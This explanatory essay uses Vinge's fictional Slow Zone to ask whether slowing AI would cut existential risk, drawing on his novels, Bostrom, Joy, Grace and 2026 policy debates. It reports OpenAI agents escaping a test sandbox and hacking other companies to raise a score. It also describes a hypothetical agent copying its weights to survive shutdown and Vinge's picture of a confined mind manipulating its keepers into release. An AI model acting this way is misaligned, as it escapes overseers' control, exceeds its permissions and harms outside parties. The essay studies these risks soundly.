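# Vinge's Slow Zone and whether deliberately slowing technology could reduce existential risk from advanced AI

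## What the Slow Zone is and what question it raises

The Slow Zone is a region of the galaxy in the science fiction of Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and computer scientist. Earth lies inside it. Within the Slow Zone, nothing can travel faster than light and no machine can become more intelligent than a person. Physical law imposes these limits, which the inhabitants did not choose and cannot lift. No known law limits the intelligence of real machines in this way, and many of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) now want the means to slow its development. The Slow Zone therefore raises a practical question, though not one Vinge asked: would people be safer from advanced AI if they deliberately slowed technology to gain time for making AI safe?

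### The four Zones

Vinge introduced the "Zones of Thought" in a 1988 story, "The Blabber", and based his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) on them. In "The Blabber", emigrants from the American Great Lakes region have settled a planet just inside the Slow Zone, and traders from further out offer advanced technology in exchange for human cultural artifacts (Brown, 2017, *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*). In the novel, the galaxy has four concentric Zones, and minds and machines can do more in Zones farther from the centre.

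| Zone | Where it lies | Intelligence | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galactic centre | Below human level only | A crew that strays in can no longer think well enough to fly out |
| Slow Zone | Next outward, with Earth inside it | Human-level living minds, no true machine minds | Slower than light |
| Beyond | Further out | Working AI, but nothing superhuman | Faster than light |
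| Transcend | The outermost region | Superhuman minds, which the characters call Powers | Faster than light |

The limits set in gradually as a ship descends from the Beyond toward the centre. Its automation degrades first, and the minds of its crew suffer less. The borders also move, so crews who work near the bottom of the Beyond often carry a slower-than-light engine and suspended-animation equipment in case the Slow Zone spreads over them and the trip home takes lifetimes. The characters do not know whether the Zones are natural or built.

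The novel's central threat is the Blight, a superhuman mind that human researchers wake in an ancient archive just past the edge of the Beyond. It goes on to take over whole civilizations. Distance from the Transcend is a kind of protection in this universe, but people in the Slow Zone must also go without everything else that their physics rules out.

### Why Vinge invented them

Outside his fiction, Vinge forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, the point after which nobody can foresee events. He reasoned that smarter minds would speed up progress, including progress in making still smarter minds, so each round would take less time than the one before. He credited the core of this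 argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines.

Vinge's claim that nobody could foresee what would follow the Singularity was as important to him as the speed of change. In *Vernor Vinge*, a 2012 Lightspeed interview, he said that Mark Twain, brought forward by time machine, would understand the twenty-first century after a day or two of explanation, but a goldfish never would. Vinge thought humans would be in the goldfish's position after the Singularity.

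This was awkward for a novelist who liked grand stories about the far future. In the 1993 essay he described science fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future" when their most careful extrapolations ended, within decades, in something they could not describe. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke (2003), in an interview for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, that interstellar empires now looked like events of a post-human era, which was sad because neither he nor his readers were post-human. A writer could get around the problem with a disaster that knocked civilization back to a level he could describe. The Zones were Vinge's other way around it, a "gimmick" that gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress". Human characters could still matter if the superhuman ones could not reach them.

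When McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, asked Vinge why no advanced aliens had turned up in the real galaxy, he replied that the Zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible" and that he had no idea what the true answer was. In a 2011 interview with the science fiction site io9, now available as Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, he said the series "turns the Singularity into something spacial rather than temporal". Stages of technology that would otherwise follow one another in time exist side by side in space, and a character can fly from one to the next. He also said that the Zones rest on a magical assumption and have nothing to do with the real Singularity.

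He also told io9, without explaining, that "in reality we're all in the Slow Zone". He can hardly have meant that he had given up on superhuman AI, because two years earlier he had told McCauley that his forecast was still on track.

Vinge never proposed creating a slow zone. In his 1993 essay, he said explicitly that he was not asking for less funding of AI research, and he argued that a ban would only hand the technology to someone else. Later readers applied the Slow Zone to AI policy, but the analogy can mislead because a law of physics binds everyone at once, needs no inspectors and cannot be broken. People who want to slow AI by agreement have to get everyone to take part, check compliance and prevent cheating.

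### What people fear from advanced AI

Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Such a loss would include a world in which people survive but can never again decide their own course. Vinge listed physical extinction among the possible outcomes of a post-human era, and told Lightspeed that avoiding existential threats was at the top of his to-do list.

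Whether superintelligence poses an existential risk depends largely on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment is difficult because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and they cannot fully predict what the training will produce. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe two ways training can go wrong. It may reward a stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, but the answers were not correct more often. The system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

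Alignment and control are different. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but safeguards might also contain a misaligned one. Extra time could therefore help by improving training or safeguards.

An incident from July 2026 shows how developers can begin to lose control of AI systems. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a sealed test environment and got onto the internet. They then hacked at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face. The agents were acting autonomously to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

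People were still in charge after the July incident, and OpenAI paused its own model training. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for something worse, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A more capable agent pursuing the same kind of score could cause this by renting cloud servers and copying onto them the numerical weights that make up its model. If its engineers noticed and switched off the original, the copies would keep running. The agent would need only a goal and enough skill, not malice, because it can't score points once it is switched off. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, though they saw relevant ones, such as autonomous operation, improving.

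### Slowdown, pause and halt

After the July incident, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself, Axios reported. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported on it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and by August 2 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324. In the full text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research itself, with effects on the speed of progress that are hard to predict. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI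 development". They wanted these tools to be available if the need arose, and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Public debate often runs three different measures together:

- A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities grow, while development continues. Pacing is the same thing.
- A pause is a complete stop to some kind of AI development for a limited time. OpenAI's stop to its own training in July was a pause, by one company.
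- A halt is a stop with no end date, which its supporters would lift only once stated safety conditions hold.

Each measure has a weakness. It is hard to tell whether a slowdown is working, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without it. A pause ends on schedule even if nobody has used the time well, and it may leave an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or know-how that allows a sudden jump when work resumes. A halt has to last until its conditions are met, and someone needs the authority to decide when they are. The policy instruments also differ. The online essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* lists commonly discussed ones, including a tax on tokens (the fragments of text that AI models process), moratoriums on data centers and six-month pauses in training. A token tax would make AI more expensive to run, which might slow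 its growth but would not stop it.

The scope of a slowdown matters as much as its length. The fictional Slow Zone limits starships and communications as well as machine minds. A real policy that slowed all technology would also delay new vaccines and AI safety research. Almost nobody in the 2026 debate asks for that; "Pacing the Frontier" is about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Slowing only AI would spare other technologies, but it would leave open other routes to superhuman intelligence. Vinge's list of these included closer links between people and machines and biological improvement of the human brain. Another option is differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones to change the order in which they arrive as well as the pace.

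### The question and the evidence

Whether to slow AI down comes to two questions. Does added time lower the total risk? And can anyone obtain the time?

The word "total" matters in the first one because a slower world spends longer exposed to other dangers, such as war or engineered disease, and waits longer for whatever help AI would have brought against them. Vinge's fictional galaxy has the same problem; he told Gizmodo that civilizations collapse a lot in the Slow Zone. The added time lowers the risk from AI only if people use it to learn how to align or contain the systems they will eventually build.

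The second question is about rivals, because companies and governments compete and a developer who slows down alone may fall behind. The answers also depend on each other, because a slowdown that only the most careful developers join gains less time than a general one and may put a less careful developer in the lead.

The evidence on these questions varies greatly in strength. Thought experiments and philosophical arguments can show which assumptions would make delay worthwhile, but not whether those assumptions are true. Economic models put numbers on the assumptions, so their results are only as reliable as the assumptions themselves. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, can show when competitors who would all prefer a slower race can keep to one. People have held back other technologies in the past, but none of them was AI. Measurements of computing power are firmer evidence,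 but only about how much effect a restriction would have and how quickly others would catch up. Draft treaties and inspection schemes show what enforcement would require. Companies and governments have already tried some slowdowns, but these are few and recent. Surveys record what researchers and the public believe, but those beliefs may be wrong.

No one can run the controlled experiment that would settle whether slowing technology reduces existential risk from advanced AI. It would require slowing technology in a random half of many worlds like this one and comparing the number of catastrophes in each half, but there is only one world. Extinction would leave no one to record the result, and if humanity slowed down and survived, no one would know whether it would have survived at full speed.

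Researchers can experiment on AI systems themselves, but realistic experiments can be dangerous. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability of a system to copy itself. They rated how well each study measured the property, how much of it the study covered, and whether the findings would carry over to real use. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence was broadest for strategic deception, while the two studies of self-copying had conflicting findings. No study scored high on carrying over to real use, and the reviewers suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties could responsibly score high. A fully realistic test of whether an AI would spread across the internet, for example, has to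 give it the chance to do so.

The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, although it appeared in October 2026, and it warns that such assessments may always trail the newest models. This lag creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma," in which policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A slowdown would give researchers time to gather evidence, but someone would have to decide to slow down before that evidence exists.

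## What Vinge's essays and novels say about holding technology back

Vinge believed that people would be safer if superhuman AI arrived slowly, but that no law could prevent its arrival. He argued against bans in his 1993 essay, in a section called "Can the Singularity be Avoided?". In his novels he imagined several worlds in which something does hold technology back, and most of them are much worse off as a result.

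### The argument against bans

Vinge allowed that superhuman intelligence might turn out to be impossible. But if it can happen, Vinge wrote, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". His argument takes only a few lines. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs like this:

1. People can create superhuman intelligence with technology.
2. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
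3. The advantage is so large that someone will pursue each advance whatever the law says, and nobody can stop everyone who tries.
4. Therefore a law or custom against these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

The three premises are all empirical, so evidence could count against each of them.

Vinge described what would count against the possibility of superhuman AI. In 1993 he expected that if superhuman AI was out of reach, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work. Ten years later he thought software was the bigger obstacle. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint of the essay with notes from 2003, includes his half-serious "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which states that the maximum capability of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under that rule,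 each doubling of computing power would add the same small amount to what software could do, and superhuman AI might never come.

Around 1998, Vinge suggested how to tell whether the Singularity was coming, in replies to critics whose comments the economist Robin Hanson had collected. He would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers were still engineering large systems deterministically, but thought the Singularity was probably on its way if the most powerful systems came from unpredictable, biology-like methods. Today's trained AI systems fit the biological description much better, so the first premise looks stronger than when he wrote it.

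The premise that each advance gives its owner an advantage is weakest for the last one, a superhuman machine, which might leave its owner worse off. Vinge wrote in his essay that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. A government that builds a machine it cannot control gains no advantage over its rivals. If every government believed this, none would have a reason to build a superhuman machine, with or without a ban.

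The essay also contains a possible reply, though Vinge did not present it as one. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, whom he imagined protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". If each step benefits whoever takes it and nobody knows which one will trigger the event, competitors can trigger it without choosing to. This reply depends on researchers being unable to tell how close they are, and better tests could change that.

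Vinge's claim about enforcement, that bans "merely" change who gets a technology first, is so sweeping that one good counterexample would refute it. This could be a technology with real military or commercial value that governments had kept anyone from acquiring for decades. The claim could also fail for AI in particular if building a superhuman system required something scarce and conspicuous that inspectors could count. Vinge examined neither possibility. The only ban he named was the fictional prohibition on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

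Even if all three premises are true and superhuman AI cannot be prevented, a ban could still delay it. Vinge's claim that "someone else will get them first" does not specify how much later that would be. Suppose the leading country obeys a ban and its nearest rival is five years behind. The ban could then delay superhuman AI by up to five years, but the rival would be the one to build it. Whether the delay is worth that depends on how far behind the rival is, how careful it is and what people do with the extra time. Vinge estimated none of these, so his argument is much stronger against permanent bans than against temporary slowdowns.

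### Why he thought confinement would fail

Vinge called confining a superhuman machine "intrinsically impractical". The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed something like this in *Engines of Creation* (1986). If people could safely confine such a machine, they could build it first and study it at leisure, so they would have less need to delay building it.

Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. The prisoner would have a year to think for every 32 seconds that passed for the masters. Vinge argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He guessed that a mind like this, faster than a human's but no deeper, would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At the same ratio, three weeks outside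 would be about 57,000 years for that mind.

Drexler also suggested building rules into the machine's mind. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

The house example assumes that the masters leave the prisoner running and act on its advice. Real keepers could run the machine only for the moments it needs to answer a question, and ignore any advice they could not check. But they would get much less out of it than a rival who gave a similar machine more freedom. The case against confinement therefore rests largely on competition, as the case against bans does, and an agreement that reduced competition would weaken both.

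### A slower transition and a better starting point

Vinge was optimistic about technology, but he admitted in 1993 that he would be more comfortable watching the Singularity from "one thousand years remove ... instead of twenty". In his replies to critics, he wrote that a slow transition "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one", although he expected a very fast one.

Vinge wrote in the 2003 notes that a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, would be very hard to plan for. A "soft takeoff" takes decades, perhaps more than a century, and leaves time for planning and careful experiments. His worst case was a hard takeoff during an arms race between two nations, in which the equivalent of decades of espionage is squeezed into the last few hours and people surrender all control to some destructive goal. A ban that pushed AI research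 into secret military programmes might make this case more likely, though Vinge did not draw that conclusion himself.

A remark from a 2007 talk complicates Vinge's preference for slowness. According to the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a summary by the talk's hosts, he doubted that AIs would exterminate humanity, because they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup. The host asked how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to spare them. "About four hours," Vinge said. He may have been joking, but the question matters to anyone who wants to slow AI down. If there is such a dangerous stage, slowing down beforehand gives people time to prepare, but slowing down during it prolongs the danger.

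Vinge thought preventing the Singularity was hopeless, so he turned to influencing how it begins. He wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that people are free to set the initial conditions, though they may not know which nudge is right. His main candidate was intelligence amplification, using computers to make people smarter instead of building separate minds. He thought this would be easier than AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. His suggestions ranged from mixed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments to direct links between computers and the brain.

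Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer, but he could not conclude that it was. Amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite", and humans carry millions of years of evolved habits that make them treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might be kinder than one based on "fang and talon". He was sure only that these projects might give people more options. He was trying to change which kind of superhuman intelligence comes first, without slowing anything down.

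### *The Peace War*: a ban that lasts fifty years

*The Peace War* (1984) is about a world government that uses force to ban technology. Officials at an American weapons laboratory take control of a device that encloses anything in an impenetrable mirrored sphere, a "bobble". They use it to seal off the world's armies, and sometimes whole cities, and then rule as the Peace Authority. According to The Alexandrian, a review site, the founders sincerely believe that the arms race will destroy humanity and that technological progress feeds it.

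According to the plot summary in Kirkus Reviews (1984), the Authority bans high-energy devices and biological research. Plagues follow, and the world outside its enclaves slides back toward primitive conditions. Rebels called Tinkers secretly keep developing technology. About fifty years later, they build a bobble generator that needs little power, unlike the Authority's, and use it to attack the regime.

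The Authority's ban lasts fifty years, much longer than the 1993 essay would lead anyone to expect, but the Authority maintains it by holding a monopoly on an irresistible weapon and using it against anyone who resists. Even so, the Tinkers advance through mathematics and computing, which take little energy and are easy to hide. The Authority also misunderstands its own weapon. It assumes that people inside a bobble suffocate, but time stops for them, and the early bobbles burst after about fifty years. A government that suppresses research may not discover that its means of enforcement will eventually fail.

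The sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), takes place long after the ban has ended. Walton (2009) explains in *Murder in deep time* that everyone on Earth suddenly disappears in a Singularity, except people inside bobbles. The Alexandrian dates the disappearance to the twenty-second century. The Authority had suppressed technology to stop wars, not to prepare for superhuman intelligence, and the delay did not prevent it.

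### *A Fire Upon the Deep*: an emergency brake

In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the Blight is spreading through the Beyond. A refugee ship has carried a "Countermeasure" away from the laboratory where the Blight woke. When one of the heroes activates it, the Slow Zone expands by thousands of light years and engulfs the Blight. It also engulfs thousands of civilizations that depend on technology that no longer works, and trillions of their inhabitants die.

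The Countermeasure avoids every difficulty in Vinge's argument against bans because it works by changing physical law. No government has anything like it. Even in the novel, people do not design it, and the man who triggers it can do so only because a dying superhuman mind put the necessary knowledge in his head.

The deaths are more relevant to policy than the device because they come from removing technology that people already rely on. If the Slow Zone had always covered those worlds, their inhabitants would have built a civilization that worked within its limits. Similarly, a halt to AI would do more harm after hospitals, power grids and food supply came to depend on it than before. It could still be worth doing if the alternative was bad enough, as it seems to be in the novel. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes the Blight as absorbing millions of civilizations.

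The slowdown may not have ended the danger either. In the 2011 sequel, *The Children of the Sky*, the survivors face a threat from what remains of the Blight, which the SF Encyclopedia describes as still destroying cultures in its path.

### *A Deepness in the Sky*: life under a ceiling

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place entirely inside the Slow Zone, about 8,000 years from now. Its characters do not know that the Zones exist and think they have reached the limits of technology. *A Finite Future* (Walton, 2011) lists what they have as better medicine, suspended animation and slower-than-light starships, all running on software that generations of programmers have patched. The characters call AI and the other things they cannot have "Failed Dreams". Most of them live contentedly enough, trading, raising families and trying to understand the aliens they have found.

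Their civilizations keep collapsing, though. In the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Interstellar travel, mercantile networks, bureaucracy and decentralization* (2020), William Stoddard and Michael Grossberg attribute the collapses to collectivism, state power and "subtle computational failures". Vinge described one collapse in detail to Prometheus (1999), the same group's newsletter. He wanted to show how a rich, educated and reasonable society could fail without an invasion or natural disaster, even with thousands of years of history to learn from.

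In Vinge's account, the society keeps making itself more efficient, for instance by holding smaller stocks and relying on just-in-time deliveries. Its people know this is risky, because without slack a small breakdown can spread. Interest groups slowly win special rules for themselves, an idea Vinge took from an economist whose name he could not recall, probably Mancur Olson. The rules make it harder to change course, and eventually something breaks that nobody can contain. Interstellar traders arrive and perhaps save a few billion lives. But Vinge pointed out that if they had restored everything perfectly, the society would have been heading for the same disaster again. He called this "a very discouraging conclusion" and said he did not know whether it was true.

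The novel also illustrates a risk of stopping machine intelligence, which is that people will still want the work it would have done and may find worse ways to get it. One human faction, the Emergents, uses a virus to fix people's minds on a single specialty, then uses them as tools for work that machines cannot do. The hero, who has spent his life trying to end the cycle of collapse, is tempted to adopt this method but decides against it when he sees what it does to its victims.

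Vinge told Prometheus that "if we get stuck technologically I am relatively pessimistic". He thought a pleasant society with nowhere else to move to might be hard to keep going indefinitely, though he considered tyrannies hard to sustain too. He expected people to recover quickly from a crash as long as it did not kill everyone. His pessimism was about a permanent ceiling on technology as a whole. A temporary slowdown in AI alone would leave people free to solve other problems with new technology, so it would share this danger only to the extent that it grew broader or longer.

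### The 2007 talk on a world without the Singularity

Vinge returned to the subject outside fiction in February 2007, in a talk for the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking. In his notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he still called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He then imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which programmers never learn to exploit more powerful hardware. Large software projects fail so badly that customers stop asking for faster computers, manufacturers stop improving them, and research that depends on better computers stagnates.

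Vinge saw some comfort in slower progress. Technology had been changing faster than people could absorb, and a slowdown meant "there might be time for us to begin to catch up". But he thought humanity's chances of surviving the century "might become more dubious". Environmental damage, resource shortages and nuclear war would still threaten people. He thought people had already forgotten how dangerous the years from 1970 to 1990 were, when tens of thousands of nuclear weapons might have gone off within days.

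He sketched three futures that might follow:

- In "A Return to MADness", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, environmental stress pushes nations back into nuclear confrontation. One "bad afternoon" sends humanity back to the Stone Age, and it gradually dies out. The Long Now Foundation's summary adds that a Singularity might have cured the environmental stress.
- In "The Golden Age", the population falls peacefully to about three billion, education spreads and everyone enjoys a high standard of living for thousands of years.
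- In "The Wheel of Time", civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. Vinge found this much more plausible than the Golden Age, and warned that the worst of the collapses could kill everyone.

Disasters like these are part of the total risk of slowing AI, but Vinge did not quantify them. In his scenario, all of computing stagnates because software fails. Governments that deliberately slowed AI could keep other research going and use some of the extra time to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

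For a long future, Vinge wanted research on extending healthy life, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal stake in what happens then. Above all, he wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. He called human experience of civilizational risk "perilously narrow, since we have essentially one experiment to observe". Separate settlements would give people more histories to compare and make it more likely that someone survives. But he conceded that cheap access to space comes very close to having a weapon of mass destruction, so it would add to the danger for a while.

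### What the novels are evidence of

A novel can show that a chain of events is possible, at least where it does not rely on invented physics, and can reveal drawbacks that a policy argument leaves out. Anyone who assumes that a wealthy, peaceful society could safely wait as long as it liked should be able to explain why it would not end up like the one Vinge described to Prometheus. Researchers can also test parts of that story against real supply chains and interest groups.

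No novel can show how probable any of this is, because the author decides what happens. Vinge told Prometheus that the collapse was also "a narrative tool", and *The Peace War* would have had no plot if the ban had worked without trouble. His politics may have mattered too. He told the same interviewer that he became absorbed in libertarian ideas in the 1980s, and a world government that bans technology is a natural villain for a writer with those sympathies. Vivid detail can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true in full.

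Vinge valued his scenarios as a guide to which strategies might be safest and which symptoms to watch for, not as forecasts. In his replies to critics, he warned that the scenarios were not consistent with one another.

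## Arguments that delay would or would not make AI safer

Seven years after Vinge argued that bans on dangerous technology would fail, Bill Joy, a computer scientist who cofounded Sun Microsystems, called for one in his Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He wanted humanity to give up some kinds of research altogether, which he called relinquishment. Many of today's arguments about slowing AI appear in his essay or in the replies to it.

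### Relinquishment

Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) and robotics, which he thought could produce intelligent robots by 2030. He feared all three because their products could copy themselves, so an engineered germ or a robot could spread from a single accident, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also expected these technologies to be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Companies were developing them for profit, and they required mainly knowledge, which anyone can copy, while building a nuclear bomb requires mining and refining uranium.

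Joy rejected defensive shields, such as the kind of nanotechnological immune system Drexler had proposed for the planet, because he thought it might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. The only option he saw left was "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the US decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to duplicate, so creating them would eventually arm America's enemies. To check compliance, Joy wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and an ethical code for scientists, who would have to be willing to blow the whistle. He admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy.

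The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers and had helped alert him to them, but he objected to abandoning whole fields of technology. Many industries were making their products smaller for different reasons, he argued, so nobody could cancel nanotechnology as a single project. Abandoning entire fields would also deny treatments to people with cancer, drive the work underground, and give the least responsible people "a monopoly on deadly expertise". Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, nanotechnologists could agree never to build a machine that can replicate in the natural environment, or could make every replicator fetch its instructions from a secure central server.

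In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More pointed out that governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He called relinquishing dangerous technologies a utopian fantasy, and thought that enforcing it by coercion would create a dystopia.

Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses. He estimated that their harm was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computer networks, and he expected people to respond much more strongly to a deadlier threat. But engineers improved their defences against viruses by studying past attacks, and nobody could study an existential catastrophe afterwards. His narrower idea of fine-grained relinquishment has held up better. The 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" statement fits that idea because it does not cover other technology.

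### Changing the order of technologies

Like Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential (*Existential Risks*, 2002). But he made this claim mainly about technologies that need no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Frontier AI models may therefore be an exception, at least for now, because training one takes huge numbers of specialized chips.

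Bostrom also pointed out that violations of a ban matter more for some technologies than for others. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer prevents most of the damage even if some factories cheat. With destructive nanobots that replicate in the wild, a single breach could be fatal to humanity, and an uncontrollable superintelligence would be more like that case.

Bostrom expected people to evade bans, so he proposed differential technological development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted vaccines and sensors to come before biological weapons, and defences against nanobots to come before many countries could build nanobots.

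Bostrom applied the principle to AI and concluded that superintelligence should come early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of both superintelligence and nanotechnology at some point, and that it was better to face superintelligence first. A superintelligence could help people build defences against nanobots, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. His argument concerns the order in which the two technologies arrive, however, and slowing both equally would not change that order. Developing superintelligence first also helps only if the superintelligence is safe.

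In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. Like Vinge's claim about the Singularity, the conjecture gives no date, so it is compatible with any length of delay. This also makes it almost impossible to refute, because a technology that nobody has built may still be built later. Bostrom did not think the conjecture made restraint futile. He noted that scientists who call funding cuts pointless because someone else will do the work never say the same about funding increases.

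Some useful technologies arrive late even though nobody opposes them. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time. If such a valuable discovery could sit unused for eleven years by accident, economic pressure is weaker than Vinge's argument requires. However, companies are committing trillions of dollars to AI, so the pressure to develop it is much stronger than it was for penicillin.

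### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's book also distinguishes state risks from step risks. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk grows the longer the world stays in a given condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from going through a transition, and generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. Bostrom compared it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

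Delaying advanced AI would make it safer only if people used the time to identify its dangers. Delay would also add risk if the waiting period were itself dangerous.

A simple formula shows both effects. Suppose that dangers other than AI have a probability *s* of destroying humanity each year, and that a superintelligence, if it turned out safe, would end those dangers. Let *p* be the probability that the arrival of superintelligence ends in catastrophe. If people wait *T* years, humanity's chance of coming through is

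(1 − *s*)^*T* × (1 − *p*)

The first factor shrinks with each year of waiting, so delay always makes a state risk worse. The second factor improves only if *p* falls during the wait, and that requires preparation.

Suppose advanced AI would carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe if built today, and people are considering a ten-year delay. If the existential risk from other causes is 0.1% a year, the delay reduces the overall risk as long as preparation brings the AI risk below about 9.1%. If the risk from other causes is 1% a year, preparation would have to bring the AI risk below 0.5%, because ten years of waiting would add a risk of almost 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why two people who agree about AI can disagree about delay if one is more worried about nuclear war or engineered disease.

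By 2014 Bostrom considered the state risks low compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book. He therefore thought that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad. Faster progress would bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it worked. He made an exception for anyone who counts only the interests of people already alive, since advanced technology might save them from dying of other causes. Bostrom (2026) takes this point of view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

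The same summary includes a challenge from Kenzi Amodei, who suspected that Bostrom had underestimated the state risks. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of a civilization that has spread among them, so something seems to stop civilizations from getting that far. A runaway superintelligence is an unlikely cause because it would presumably spread through space and be visible itself. A disaster that strikes before anyone builds superintelligence would be a better explanation. This is only weak evidence against delay, because the obstacle might lie in our past if life hardly ever begins, and an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet.

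AI poses both a step risk and a state risk. The step risk is the arrival of superintelligence, and the state risk is the harm that weaker systems can do for as long as they are in use. A slowdown that held AI for twenty years at the level of the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 would leave twenty years in which such agents could do something worse. This is a reason to slow down early, before the systems in use become dangerous, or to improve safeguards quickly after slowing down late.

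### Grace's answers to the objections

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote her essay because people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. She used "slowing down" broadly, to include reducing general funding for AI, moving researchers from risky projects to safer ones, and stopping some kinds of work until developers could be confident that work was safe. She collected the objections she had heard and answered most of them.

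| Objection | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| Careful countries and companies would lose the race | Racing makes no sense if the prize is likely to kill the winner |
| Worldwide coordination is too hard | People often show restraint without a treaty, out of self-interest or fear of stigma |
| Nobody could convince enough people | Strangers understand the worry easily, and convincing about ten heads of AI labs might be enough |
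| It would betray friends who work on AI | Many AI researchers see a serious risk too, so caution serves them as well |
| It would buy only a few years | Research, geopolitics and public opinion can all change in that time |
| Regulators do not understand AI | Slowing an activity takes much less understanding than making it run well |
| AI research might never start again | She found this too far-fetched to argue against properly |
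| Fast progress might be safer | Possibly, and she knew of no decisive analysis either way |

She bases her answer about races on a simple game. Two players each own ten units of wealth. Building AI costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, but if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. If the rival holds back, building brings an expected loss of 1 unit, so holding back is better. If the rival builds, the expected loss is 6 units from building and 10 from holding back, so building is better. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, whereas in an ordinary arms race building is better whatever the rival does.

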